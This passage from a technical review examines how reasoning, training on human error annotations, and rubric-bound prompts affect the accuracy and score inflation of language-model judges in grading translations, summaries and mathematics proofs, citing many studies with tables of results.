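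The effect was smaller on a numerical scale from 0 to 3, where reasoning raised the ratings of wrong answers that had no explanation by 0.03 and barely changed those of right answers. The judges had 8 to 32 billion parameters and reasoned because the prompt told them to, so larger models trained extensively to reason may behave differently.

| Mechanism | Effect on quality scores | Occurs without a chain of thought? | Evidence |
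|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent argument in the answer | Usually too high, though some strong judges become stricter | Yes | Strong, from controlled experiments with many judges |
| Reliance on one source | Too high for answers that resemble it, too low for other good answers | Probably | Moderate for scores that are too high; mostly individual cases for scores that are too low |
| Reasons that leave out the cause | Either direction | Yes, in explanations written after the verdict | Strong that it happens, weak that it changes scores |
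| Merged criteria | Towards the general impression | Yes | Moderate for merging, weak for any added effect of reasoning |

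## When does free reasoning make a judge more accurate?

Some judging errors happen because the judge has to decide before it can check the answer. Suppose a student writes that 17 × 24 = 418. A judge that must give its verdict immediately can only go by how plausible the number looks. If it can reason first, it can do the multiplication, get 408 and mark the answer wrong. Reasoning helps here because it gives the judge evidence it didn't have.

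### Answers that the judge can check

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning makes judges more accurate, using three small Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Users can turn thinking on or off in these models, so each model judged the same pairs of RewardBench answers with and without a chain of thought. The prompt was identical, and the judges saw each pair in both orders.

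Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points at all three sizes. These are the results for the largest model, along with two ways of helping a judge that doesn't think:

| RewardBench set | No thinking | Thinking | Rubric, no thinking | Seven worked examples, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.2 | 94.3 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 78.8 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 91.7 |
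| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| Average | 79.1 | 89.7 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from two of the four sets, Reasoning and Chat Hard. Reasoning consists of mathematics and code, where a judge can work through the problem and find the mistake. In Chat Hard, the better answer is difficult to spot. On ordinary chat, the judge was already right 95% of the time, so it had little room to improve. Thinking took only 1.8 times the computation of the basic judge. The seven worked examples took about eight times as much and improved accuracy by less than half as many points.

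The exception was safety, where a rubric without thinking reached 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for thinking without a rubric. The gap was larger for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, at 84.5% against 71.7%. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety grading depends on a policy. If someone asks how to pick the lock on their own shed, a judge can't tell from the question alone whether the right response is to help or to refuse. The rubrics defined a correct refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests.

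The other results for the 4-billion-parameter model support this explanation. Worked examples and a reference answer also beat thinking on safety, so the judge seems to have lacked information about the standard. On mathematics and code, where the judge could find mistakes by working through the problem, the rubric added only 1.5 points. The main results don't include a judge that used both a rubric and thinking, so they don't show whether the benefits add up.

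A judge also needs some ability before a rubric or reasoning can help. The smallest model scored 48.1% on safety with thinking and 44.0% with the rubric, both below the 50% expected from guessing. But it improved on the Reasoning set, from 51.5% to 70.3%.

### Resistance to irrelevant cues

Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict when something irrelevant changed. Their changes included swapping the order of the answers, adding a sentence claiming that 90% of people preferred one of them, and having a model make the worse answer longer. Across six such tests, the judge kept its verdict in an average of 85% of cases without thinking and 91% with it. The largest improvement was for lengthened answers, from 73.9% to 83.5%.

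Some of this consistency probably comes from accuracy, because a judge is easily swayed by the order of two solutions when it can't tell which is right. On the Reasoning set, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, about as much as accuracy did. The share stayed at 95.3% on ordinary chat, where accuracy barely changed.

Reasoning doesn't remove these biases. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models were still susceptible to the biases seen in ordinary judges, although they resisted them better on factual content. *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that reasoning models are better judges but still biased.

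### Judges that prefer their own mistakes

Reasoning can also correct a judge that overrates its own work. A model that solves a problem incorrectly may make the same mistake when it judges the solution, and then prefer its own wrong answer to another model's right one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured how often this happens in mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check which answers were right. They called the measure harmful self-preference:

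harmful self-preference = A / B,

where B is the number of pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right, and A is the number of those pairs in which the judge prefers its own. Each judge compared its answers with those of seven other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and if it chose a different winner each time, the result counted as a tie.

The judges worked in three ways. Some gave only a verdict, and the same models also judged after writing a chain of thought. For the third condition, Chen and colleagues used versions of similar models that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1. These are the averages for five judges:

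| Task | Verdict only | Chain of thought | Long chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual questions | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Programming | 52% | 32% | 11% |

Harmful self-preference fell at each step for every judge on every task. This is strong evidence that reasoning can remove one kind of inflation, because a judge that prefers its own wrong answer overrates it relative to the other answer. The first two columns give the more controlled comparison because the model stays the same. The models in the last column had different training and wrote different answers, so they were judging different mistakes.

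The size of the drop in any one case is uncertain. Strong models seldom get a mathematics problem wrong when a weaker model gets it right, so some of the percentages behind these averages are based on very few pairs. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, always preferred its own wrong answers to one weaker model's correct answers, with or without a chain of thought.

The improvement was smallest on factual questions. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle, longer reasoning may only produce more arguments for that date. In mathematics and programming, it can redo the calculation or trace the code. Reasoning therefore helps a judge check an answer only if the judge has the necessary knowledge.

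Most self-preference in strong models was justified. Qwen2.5-72B judged pairs of solutions to mathematics problems in which one solution was its own and only one was right. When it preferred its own solution, that solution was right 97% of the time. But when its own solution was the wrong one, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested this model only without reasoning, so it isn't clear how much a chain of thought would have helped.

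### Translations and summaries

The benefits are less consistent when quality is a matter of degree. Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, had reasoning models and ordinary models grade translations and summaries. For translations, they used Kocmi and Federmann's prompt, which Zhan and colleagues later adapted. OpenAI's o3-mini has three effort settings, while DeepSeek-R1 has an ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The table shows how well their scores for individual passages correlated with human scores:

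| Judge | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.471 | 0.413 | 0.491 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 0.517 | 0.404 | 0.505 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.577 | 0.421 | 0.568 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.490 | 0.394 | 0.512 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.364 | 0.398 | 0.441 |

More reasoning effort clearly helped o3-mini on two of the three language pairs. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on the same two pairs and about equally well on the third. The o3-mini results are better evidence about reasoning, because only the effort setting changed. R1 and V3 also differ in their training, and Larionov and colleagues suggest that R1 may have seen too little multilingual data or not been trained specifically for evaluation.

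In one of the two DeepSeek-R1 chains of thought they publish, the judge found two minor problems in a translation but overestimated their severity. That would make its score too harsh, like the scores Zhan and colleagues' judges gave error-free translations. This is a single example, though, and in the other chain the judge identified the errors correctly.

On summaries, o3-mini's average correlation with human scores was almost the same at all three effort levels. DeepSeek-R1 again did worse than DeepSeek-V3 overall, with an average correlation of 0.351 against 0.399. R1 was worse on coherence, relevance and fluency, but much better on consistency, which is whether the facts in the summary match the article. Its correlation on consistency was 0.565, against 0.331 for V3.

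That fits the idea that reasoning helps with things a judge can check, since it can check consistency by comparing the summary with the article fact by fact. But the pattern didn't hold for every model. On consistency, only one of three smaller models trained on R1's output beat its ordinary counterpart, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o mini.

### Why longer reasoning went with lower scores

Larionov and colleagues also found that most of the reasoning models wrote more when they gave lower scores. For translations, the correlation between the number of reasoning tokens and the score was −0.35 for o3-mini at low effort and −0.47 at high effort. It was weaker for two of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (−0.21 and −0.15) and almost zero for R1 itself.

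This correlation compares different translations rather than different amounts of reasoning about the same one, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge harsher. For the ferry notice, the judge has to describe and classify two errors in the flawed translation, so it might write 600 tokens about it and score it −6, then write 200 tokens about the clean one and score it 0. The errors cause both the longer reasoning and the lower score. If the judge wrote another 400 tokens about the clean translation, its score could stay at 0.

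The length of a passage can have the same effect. A long paragraph takes more tokens to check than a short sentence and can contain more errors. In both cases, the number of reasoning tokens would predict the score even if the reasoning did not affect it.

A direct test would compare o3-mini's average scores for the same translations at low and high reasoning effort, but Larionov and colleagues report only correlations with human scores.

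### How much reasoning is enough?

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2026) reports that judges' performance improved steadily as they generated more reasoning tokens. The judges assessed solutions both as a whole and step by step. When they picked the best of several solutions, using extra computation for judging could improve the final result as much as using it to write solutions.

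Other recent results suggest that the benefit depends on the model and on how much it already reasons. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, quadrupling Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning made no difference to its agreement with human graders. But on a different sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting. At minimal effort, it was hardly better than a judge that fails every proof, which would have agreed with the graders on about 69% of that sample.

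Gemini already wrote about 2,400 tokens per proof at its default setting, enough to compare a proof with the reference solution that all the judges received. GPT-OSS-120B started with minimal reasoning, so it had much more room to improve. Other differences between the models could also explain the result, because nobody tested Gemini at minimal effort.

Frohn's study of mathematics conversations shows a similar levelling off in GPT-5.4. The model's chance-corrected agreement with human graders rose from 0.70 without reasoning to 0.76 at low effort, where it used an average of only 42 reasoning tokens, and was still 0.76 at medium and high effort. Gemini 3 Flash's agreement was 0.71 at its two lowest settings, where it used no reasoning tokens in Frohn's sample, and 0.78 at medium effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement was 0.79 at every setting, and its reasoning grew only from 100 to 124 tokens.

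A little reasoning may have hurt the two smaller GPT-5.4 models. Mini's accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.71 at low effort and Nano's from 0.75 to 0.70, and both recovered at medium effort. Across all five models, more effort improved accuracy on average, but the change from one level to the next was never statistically significant.

Even the judges without reasoning in this study were prompted to write up to 25 words of explanation before their decision. The study therefore compares a very short visible chain of thought with a longer hidden one, and can't show how a judge would do without explaining anything first. The judges were also told to mark a criterion as met only if they were confident, which could have made them stricter at every level.

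These conversations suit a judge that checks each criterion in turn, because each was either met or not. There is less evidence for essays, where graders weigh several qualities without a single correct answer. In the essay study by Yoshida that Frohn cites, o3-mini and o4-mini had chance-corrected agreement below 0.55 with experts on a three-level scale. Those were small models from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

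### Smaller and larger judges

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, compared judges of different sizes on answers to questions about images. Human annotators had compared each pair of answers on several criteria, such as factual accuracy and conciseness, and often preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. The judges assessed one criterion per request. The table shows how often they agreed with the annotators, in per cent:

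| Judge | Open-ended tasks, thinking off | Thinking on | Reasoning tasks, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 | 65.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |

Thinking helped both smaller judges, especially on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and puzzles. It made little difference to the larger ones. InternVL3.5-38B dropped 1.6 points on reasoning tasks, but that is only about seven of 425 judgments, so it could be chance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models can already apply the criteria without thinking at length.

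Only the InternVL comparisons use the same model with thinking on and off. The Qwen comparisons use separately trained thinking and non-thinking versions, which may be why the difference was larger for Qwen3-VL-8B. As in Frohn's study, the judges with thinking turned off still wrote a justification before their verdict.

For the reasoning tasks, Xiong and colleagues kept only pairs in which both final answers were right or both were wrong, so the judges had to compare the steps. The improvement on these tasks didn't come from finding out which final answer was right. Reasoning can therefore help with work that a judge can check in parts, even when the final answers don't show which response is better.

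Thinking also made the small judges better at keeping criteria separate. Xiong and colleagues took pairs of answers where annotators preferred one on some criteria and the other on others, and measured how often the judge also favored different answers on at least two of those criteria. On open-ended tasks, thinking raised this share from 45% to 62% for InternVL3.5-8B, but only from 62% to 64% for the 38-billion-parameter version. These increases are evidence against the idea that reasoning generally makes judges merge criteria.

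However, the judges had considered each criterion in a separate request. When Xiong and colleagues put all the criteria into one request, GPT-4o's verdicts differed across criteria on only 39% of such open-ended pairs, down from 66%. The rate for the reasoning model o4-mini fell less, from 65% to 59%. Judges that reason therefore seem to assess criteria more independently when each criterion has its own chain of thought.

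### Better choices and higher scores

Much of the best evidence for reasoning comes from pairwise judging. Jayarao, Chen, Xiong and their colleagues all asked judges which of two answers was better. Wang and colleagues, in their tests of sharpening, also found that reasoning helped judges rank two answers but usually hurt when they scored each answer separately. Finding a single decisive mistake can help a judge choose between two answers, but to score an answer, the judge must also decide how many points to deduct for that mistake.

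A judge can get better at choosing while its scores become more inflated. In this invented example, a judge scores two answers from 1 to 10:

| | Human score | Judge without reasoning | Judge with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker answer | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Better answer | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Signed bias | | −0.5 | +2 |

The judge can't tell the two answers apart without reasoning. When it reasons, it picks the better one and gets the gap between their scores right, but it scores both two points too high. A pairwise test would show the improvement but not the inflation. Correlations, such as those Larionov and colleagues report, wouldn't show the inflation either.

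This combination may also occur in practice. In Cai and colleagues' study, reasoning raised judges' ratings of both right and wrong answers about images. In *Multi-Crit*, it improved the choices of several judges of similar size. The tasks and models differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show why better choices aren't evidence of accurate scores.

The study of mathematical proofs is one of the few here that report whether judges score too high or too low on average. Its judges graded proofs from 0 to 7, and it compared three of them with human scores on 400 proofs. All three reasoned before scoring, but their errors went in different directions. On average, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.51 points too high, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.79 points too low, and GPT-OSS-120B 0.02 points too high.

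On the full set of 1,000 proofs, Gemma's generous scoring led it to pass 183 that the human graders had failed. Some of these mistakes may come from the scale, because the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. A judge whose assessment fell at 4 or 5 had to give a 1 or a 6, and a 6 was a pass.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* doesn't break these errors down by effort, so it is unclear whether GPT-OSS-120B became stricter or more lenient as its agreement with human graders improved.

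## Does training a judge on human scoring steps correct its scores?

Zhan and colleagues responded to the overestimation by training their judges on human error annotations. Their method, ThinMQM (short for thinking-calibrated MQM), replaces the judge's long, unconstrained reasoning with a short list of errors and a sum. The trained judges agreed more closely with human graders and reasoned far less, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the training helped.

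### Turning annotations into chains of thought

The training data come from the 2023 edition of the competition that supplied the test data. Human graders marked the errors in English–German and Chinese–English translations and rated each error's severity. Zhan and colleagues cut the larger set to balance the two, which left 11,960 translations, about 5,980 per language pair.

They then put each annotation into a fixed template. In this invented example, the German translation has the wrong departure time and a singular verb where it needs a plural:

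| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | The ferry leaves at nine. Dogs must stay ashore. |
| Translation | Die Fähre fährt um acht ab. Hunde muss an Land bleiben. |
| Instructions (shortened) | Find and classify the errors. Deduct 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. |
| Reasoning: opening (shortened) | Okay, let's tackle this translation quality assessment task. |
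| Reasoning: errors | Critical: no-error. Major: accuracy/mistranslation, "acht". Minor: fluency/grammar, "muss". |
| Reasoning: sum | Finally, I can calculate the final score: −5 − 1 = −6 |
| Answer | Score: −6 |

The judge takes the first three rows as input and learns to write the other four. For an error-free translation, all three error lists read "no-error" and the score is 0.

Apart from the fixed wording, the chain contains only the human annotation and the sum calculated from it, with no explanation of why a phrase is wrong. The untrained judges already gave a similar error list as their answer, after reasoning freely. ThinMQM moves the list into the reasoning, replacing everything the judge used to write there.

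The training objective is the standard one for language models:

θ′ = argmin_θ Σ_(x, w) Σ_t −log p_θ(w_t | x, w₁, …, w_{t−1}).

Here x is the input, w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the chain and the final score, and θ is the model's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives each token of the target text as high a probability as possible, given everything before it. If "acht" is a single token and the judge gives it a probability of 0.2 as the next item under "Major", the token adds 1.61 to the total loss. At a probability of 0.8, it adds only 0.22.

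The fixed phrases soon add almost nothing to the training loss because they are the same in every example. The judge then mainly learns which errors human graders mark and how serious they consider them. Unlike TRACT's objective, this one doesn't account for how far a wrong score is from the right one.

Zhan and colleagues trained QwQ-32B and the two distilled models in this way, with four passes through the data. They gave each judge the type of input that had worked best for it before training, which was the source text for QwQ-32B and a human reference translation for the two smaller models.

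### Better agreement with less reasoning

These are the results before and after training, on the same 2024 data as before:

| Judge | Average of all six results | German segments | Spanish segments | Chinese segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 68.3 → 72.2 | 46.8 → 52.5 | 68.0 → 69.2 | 46.9 → 56.1 |
| 8B | 64.9 → 70.8 | 42.9 → 48.6 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 43.5 → 51.0 |
| 7B | 61.1 → 69.8 | 42.9 → 48.5 | 68.0 → 68.0 | 43.5 → 51.3 |
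| Constant score | – | 42.9 | 68.0 | 43.5 |

Training raised average agreement by 3.9 points for the 32B model, 5.9 for the 8B and 8.7 for the 7B. The trained 7B model scored higher than the untrained DeepSeek-R1 (68.8), which is almost a hundred times its size. Both small judges rose clearly above the floor for German and Chinese segments, but the 7B model stayed at the floor for Spanish. The training data contained no English–Spanish or Japanese–Chinese translations, so the improvement carried over to new language pairs.

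The 32B judge also scored slightly higher than xCOMET, which averaged 71.9. That lead is too small to mean much, because three repeat runs of the trained judge averaged 72.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The gain for German shrank more in the repeats. The judge's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 79.8 to 83.2 in the main test, but the repeats averaged only 80.7.

The trained judges used about 35 times fewer reasoning tokens. For English–German, QwQ-32B took 12 minutes to grade 1,000 translations before training and 40 seconds afterwards, on the same four GPUs.

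Zhan and colleagues attribute the better agreement mainly to the distribution of scores moving closer to the human one, especially for error-free segments, but they show this only in plots. The segment results fit their account, because a judge that stops marking nonexistent errors in clean translations will match more of the ties in the human scores. But neither result shows that flawed translations now get the right score. A judge that simply marked fewer errors overall would correctly give a 0 to a clean translation of a ferry notice, but might also give a 0 to a translation with the wrong departure time.

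A further test used Hindi–Chinese translations published after the models' training data ended:

| Judge | Correlation across segments | Correlation across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B judge | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Trained 8B judge | 47.5 | 50.3 |
| Trained 32B judge | 57.4 | 63.4 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 47.8 | 62.5 |

The 32B judge clearly outperformed xCOMET-XXL at scoring individual segments. The comparison across systems is weak evidence because the dataset covers fewer than four translation systems. Zhan and colleagues also left the untrained judges out of this test, so it shows that a trained judge can handle an unfamiliar language pair, but not whether training improved its performance there.

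The trained 32B judge still disagreed with human graders most often about minor errors, especially minor mistranslations. More training may not remove this disagreement, because human graders disagree with each other too. *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a check from the 2025 competition in which a second group of people marked errors in translations that already had official annotations. In six language pairs, only 11% to 31% of the second group's marks matched the official annotations.

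### What the training changed

ThinMQM changed the structure of the reasoning, its length and the judge's exposure to human labels at once, and any of these changes could have reduced the number of false errors. A judge that must list errors by severity may drop vague objections that fit no category. A judge that writes less has fewer opportunities to raise objections. Training on thousands of human annotations also teaches a judge what people don't count as errors, which could make it less harsh however it reasons.

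Training on human labels could also correct the untrained judges' looser use of the 25-point penalty, because the examples show how rarely people apply it. The instructions also changed, since the new template states the penalties and the old prompt did not.

Dang and colleagues found direct evidence that the mix of training examples affects how harsh a judge is. When they trained a judge by reinforcement learning on too many error-free translations, it began to call most translations error-free. They settled on a 30% share of error-free translations for whole sentences. ThinMQM's training set presumably contained many error-free translations too, which alone could have taught the judge to mark fewer errors.

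Fine-tuning on about 12,000 human-annotated translations makes these judges agree better with people, and a judge doesn't need long reasoning to reach this level of agreement. But the experiment doesn't show that free reasoning inflated the errors and the rubric's steps corrected them.

Zhan and colleagues report no judge trained on scores alone, or on short reasoning without the rubric. The table shows what such controls could look like for the flawed ferry notice:

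| Training text | Human labels | Short reasoning | Rubric steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinMQM's error lists and sum, then "Score: −6" | Errors and score | Yes | Yes |
| "Score: −6" | Score only | No reasoning | No |
| "The departure time is wrong and the verb should be plural. Score: −6" | Errors and score | Yes | No |
| Error lists and sum written by the untrained judge itself | None | Yes | Yes |

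The short free comment in the third row would test whether the rubric matters. It gives the judge the same human findings as ThinMQM in about as many words, but without the severity lists or the sum. If both judges had the same signed bias, on clean and on flawed translations, the rubric's steps would have contributed nothing to the correction. If only ThinMQM's bias moved close to zero, the steps would explain the correction. The last row would show whether the steps and the brevity help without any human labels.

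These controls would be fairly easy to run, since Zhan and colleagues released their code and three trained models, and suitable human comments exist for at least one language pair. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) describes 5,000 English–Malayalam translations, each with scores from three people and short remarks about the translation's quality.

### Evidence from other trained judges

Some later studies of translation judges separate factors that the ThinMQM experiment combined, though none repeats the experiment. They also show that models can mark too many errors without long reasoning. *TQLite* (Jawade and Wolfe, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with thinking turned off and found that they marked far more errors than other models did. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem.

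Dang and colleagues' own judge provides the most useful comparison. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model to mark errors in three steps: divide the translation into short units, look for errors in each unit, and assign each error a severity. The model first learned from human annotations without any chain of thought, and then practised reasoning through reinforcement learning on 1,000 translation pairs. The table shows how well the words it marked matched those marked by human graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match:

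| Judge | Chinese–English | English–German | English–Russian | English–Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one step | 0.220 | 0.158 | 0.183 | 0.092 |
| Before training, three steps | 0.234 | 0.173 | 0.251 | 0.047 |
| After training, reasoning skipped | 0.290 | 0.268 | 0.343 | 0.287 |
| After training, with reasoning | 0.307 | 0.286 | 0.358 | 0.285 |

Training made the largest difference for every language pair. Asking the untrained model to follow the three steps helped on three pairs, most clearly English–Russian, and hurt on English–Marathi. After training, reasoning before the answer added less than 0.02. This suggests that human labels produced much of the improvement in ThinMQM too, although Dang and colleagues measured error marking, not scores.

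After training, the share of the same judge's marked text that matched the human annotations on Chinese–English rose from 16% to 24%, but the share of human-marked errors it found fell from 40% to 37%. On English–German, both shares rose. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, found 71% of the human-marked text on Chinese–English, but only 12% of the text it marked matched the human annotations.

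Dang and colleagues also tested whether a judge needs chains of thought in its training data. They had a much larger model write ten reasoned answers for each of 10,000 training examples and kept the answer closest to the human annotation. They trained one copy of the judge on the reasoning and the answer, and another on the answer alone. On English–German, the copy trained with reasoning scored 0.192 and the other scored 0.195. After the same reinforcement learning, they scored 0.215 and 0.229. The larger model's reasoning was unconstrained, so this comparison is evidence against training on unconstrained chains, but it doesn't test ThinMQM's short ones.

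Another of their experiments suggests that dividing the task into steps may help a judge even when it writes no reasoning. They trained the judge without any chain of thought, either on the whole task at once or on the three separate steps. With the same number of training examples, training on the separate steps gave 0.267 and training on the whole task gave 0.232.

Other judges improved without human error annotations or without the MQM steps. Jawade and Wolfe trained two Gemma 3 models on about 99,000 error lists from OpenAI's reasoning models. They kept only translations on which those models' scores agreed exactly. The text the judges were trained to produce contained no reasoning. The 12-billion-parameter judge's average segment accuracy rose from 52.6 to 55.0. The 4-billion-parameter judge ended at 53.1, between one baseline in the paper (53.4) and another for the same prompt (50.0),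 so it is unclear whether it improved.

In *Remedy-R*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning but dropped the error lists and penalties. Their judge analyses accuracy, fluency and completeness in its own words, then gives a score from 0 to 100. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 60,000 pairs of translations with human scores. The reward was zero if the judge ranked a pair wrongly, and otherwise shrank as its scores moved away from the human ones. They included this distance from the human scores because ranking alone doesn't teach a judge how high or low its scores should be. Scores of 100 and 99 rank two translations in the same order as 100 and 0. The judge outperformed xCOMET-XXL on the 2024 data. A judge can therefore perform well without MQM's scoring steps, although Tan and colleagues used different base models from Zhan and colleagues and five times as many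 training examples.

The evidence on training with scores alone is mixed. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) reports that language models matched the best specialised graders on individual translation segments only after fine-tuning on scores. But in *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), which covers other rating tasks, a model trained only on final ratings did slightly worse overall than the untrained model, and worse than one trained on ratings with reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reasoning judges were effective at training other models only if they had learned from a stronger judge's reasoning. A version of ThinMQM trained on bare scores might therefore fail, but that would show the value of a chain of thought, not of the rubric in particular.

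Researchers have run controls much like the missing ones on a related task, producing translations. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to reason in structured steps: drafting a translation, correcting the meaning, improving the fluency and revising where necessary. This model translated better than models trained on ordinary translation or generic reasoning. The result makes it more plausible that structure also helps judges. However, each of those steps can improve the draft, whereas ThinMQM's chain records errors without a step for checking whether they are real.

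## Do rubric-bound prompts do better than free reasoning?

Developers can also constrain a judge's reasoning without retraining the judge, by changing the prompt and the program that processes its output. This works even with commercial models available only through an online service. It also allows cleaner experiments than ThinMQM did, because researchers can give one unchanged model several prompts and compare its scores.

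### From criteria to a score

Most of these methods use some or all of five steps. Developers fix the criteria before grading starts, so that the judge doesn't reinterpret them for each answer. The judge decides on each criterion separately and quotes the text that supports each decision. A program then computes the total by a fixed rule. Finally, the program converts the total to the human graders' scale, using a sample of answers that people have scored.

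Suppose a chatbot plays Mara, a gruff lighthouse keeper in 1890 who has never left her island. A user asks how she spends her winter evenings, and the chatbot replies, "Evenings are long here. I trim the lamp and mend the nets. Sometimes I put the radio on. I slept badly when I lived in London. I hope that helps!" A judge rates how well the reply stays in character on a scale from 1 to 10.

If the judge reasons freely, it might write, "The lamp and the nets are lovely touches, and the short sentences suit a gruff keeper. The radio is a small slip, but the voice is convincing. Score: 8." The judge has excused one mistake and missed two others.

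Under the procedure, the judge gets four criteria and marks each as met (2), partly met (1) or not met (0):

| Criterion | Quoted evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a lighthouse keeper's work | "I trim the lamp" | 2 |
| Sounds gruff throughout | "Evenings are long here", but also "I hope that helps!" | 1 |
| Fits her life story | "when I lived in London" | 0 |
| Mentions nothing invented after 1890 | "I put the radio on" | 0 |

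The reply gets 3 of 8 points. On a scale from 1 to 10, that is

1 + 9 × 3/8 = 4.4,

which the program rounds to 4. Now suppose that in the sample with human scores, 30% of the replies got a 4 or lower from this procedure, and 30% got a 5 or lower from people. The procedure is slightly severe at this point of the scale, so the program changes the 4 to a 5.

The judge can no longer use the good atmosphere to excuse the radio, because the two belong to different criteria and a program adds up the results. The judge can still get a decision wrong. A program can check that a quotation appears in the reply, but it is much harder to check that the quotation supports the decision.

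The example follows the scoring in RULERS, the system that *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* describes. A language model turns the human rubric into a checklist with score descriptions and rules for evidence, and the system reuses the same checklist for every text. RULERS puts the whole checklist into one request. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, instead send the judge one request per criterion and also let it answer that it can't assess a criterion. With yes-or-no criteria, their total is

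score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ (positive wᵢ),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, so meeting it lowers the score.

One good reason not to let the judge set the total score is that its overall verdict can depart from its verdicts on the separate criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) compared the two on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of chatbot answers. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criteria explained less than 10% of the variation in the overall verdicts. Popular judges also barely distinguished most of the criteria from one another, with correlations above 0.93.

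### Free and structured reasoning in mathematics grading

*Rethinking LLM Judges* reports the most direct comparison of free and structured reasoning. It tested five models on two sets of human-graded competition mathematics, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Unconstrained reasoning often made the judges less consistent and did not significantly change their performance. A structured chain of thought restored the lost consistency, and often brought the judges closer to the human grades than scoring without any chain of thought. The benefit was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

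Sharpening could explain the loss of consistency, because different free-reasoning chains can each make the judge confident in a different score. But the findings concern consistency and agreement with human grades, so they don't show whether free reasoning raised or lowered the scores.

Comparative prompting, which is simpler than a structured chain, was the most consistently strong method. The judge compares the student's solution with a reference answer in a single pass. This method was among the top three for correlation with human grades on all five models, and the best on three of them. Elaborate pipelines, such as a debate between models, consistently did worse than simpler strategies. Lin's exam graders also owed much of their accuracy to the official answer, so in mathematics a judge may need a correct solution more than a prescribed way of reasoning.

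*Mixture of Graders* tested 13 grading strategies on the same two collections and found that comparative prompting did best on average, but that in hindsight another strategy was best on 76% of the problems. That is less than the about 92% expected if all 13 strategies were equally good and chance decided which was best on each problem.

Some of the differences between problems are real, however. The researchers trained a small model to choose a strategy using only the problem and the reference answer, and it beat the best fixed strategy for every open-weight judge on Putnam-AXIOM-Grading, reducing mean squared error by up to 27.8%. Squared error falls both when scores move closer to the human level and when they scatter less, so the reduction doesn't show how much inflation, if any, disappeared.

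### What a marking scheme does to generous judges

Better evidence about inflation comes from Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. They had experts grade 435 proofs by language models on a scale of 0 to 7, and then tested six judges on the same proofs. Each judge worked with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. The table shows the signed bias:

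| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

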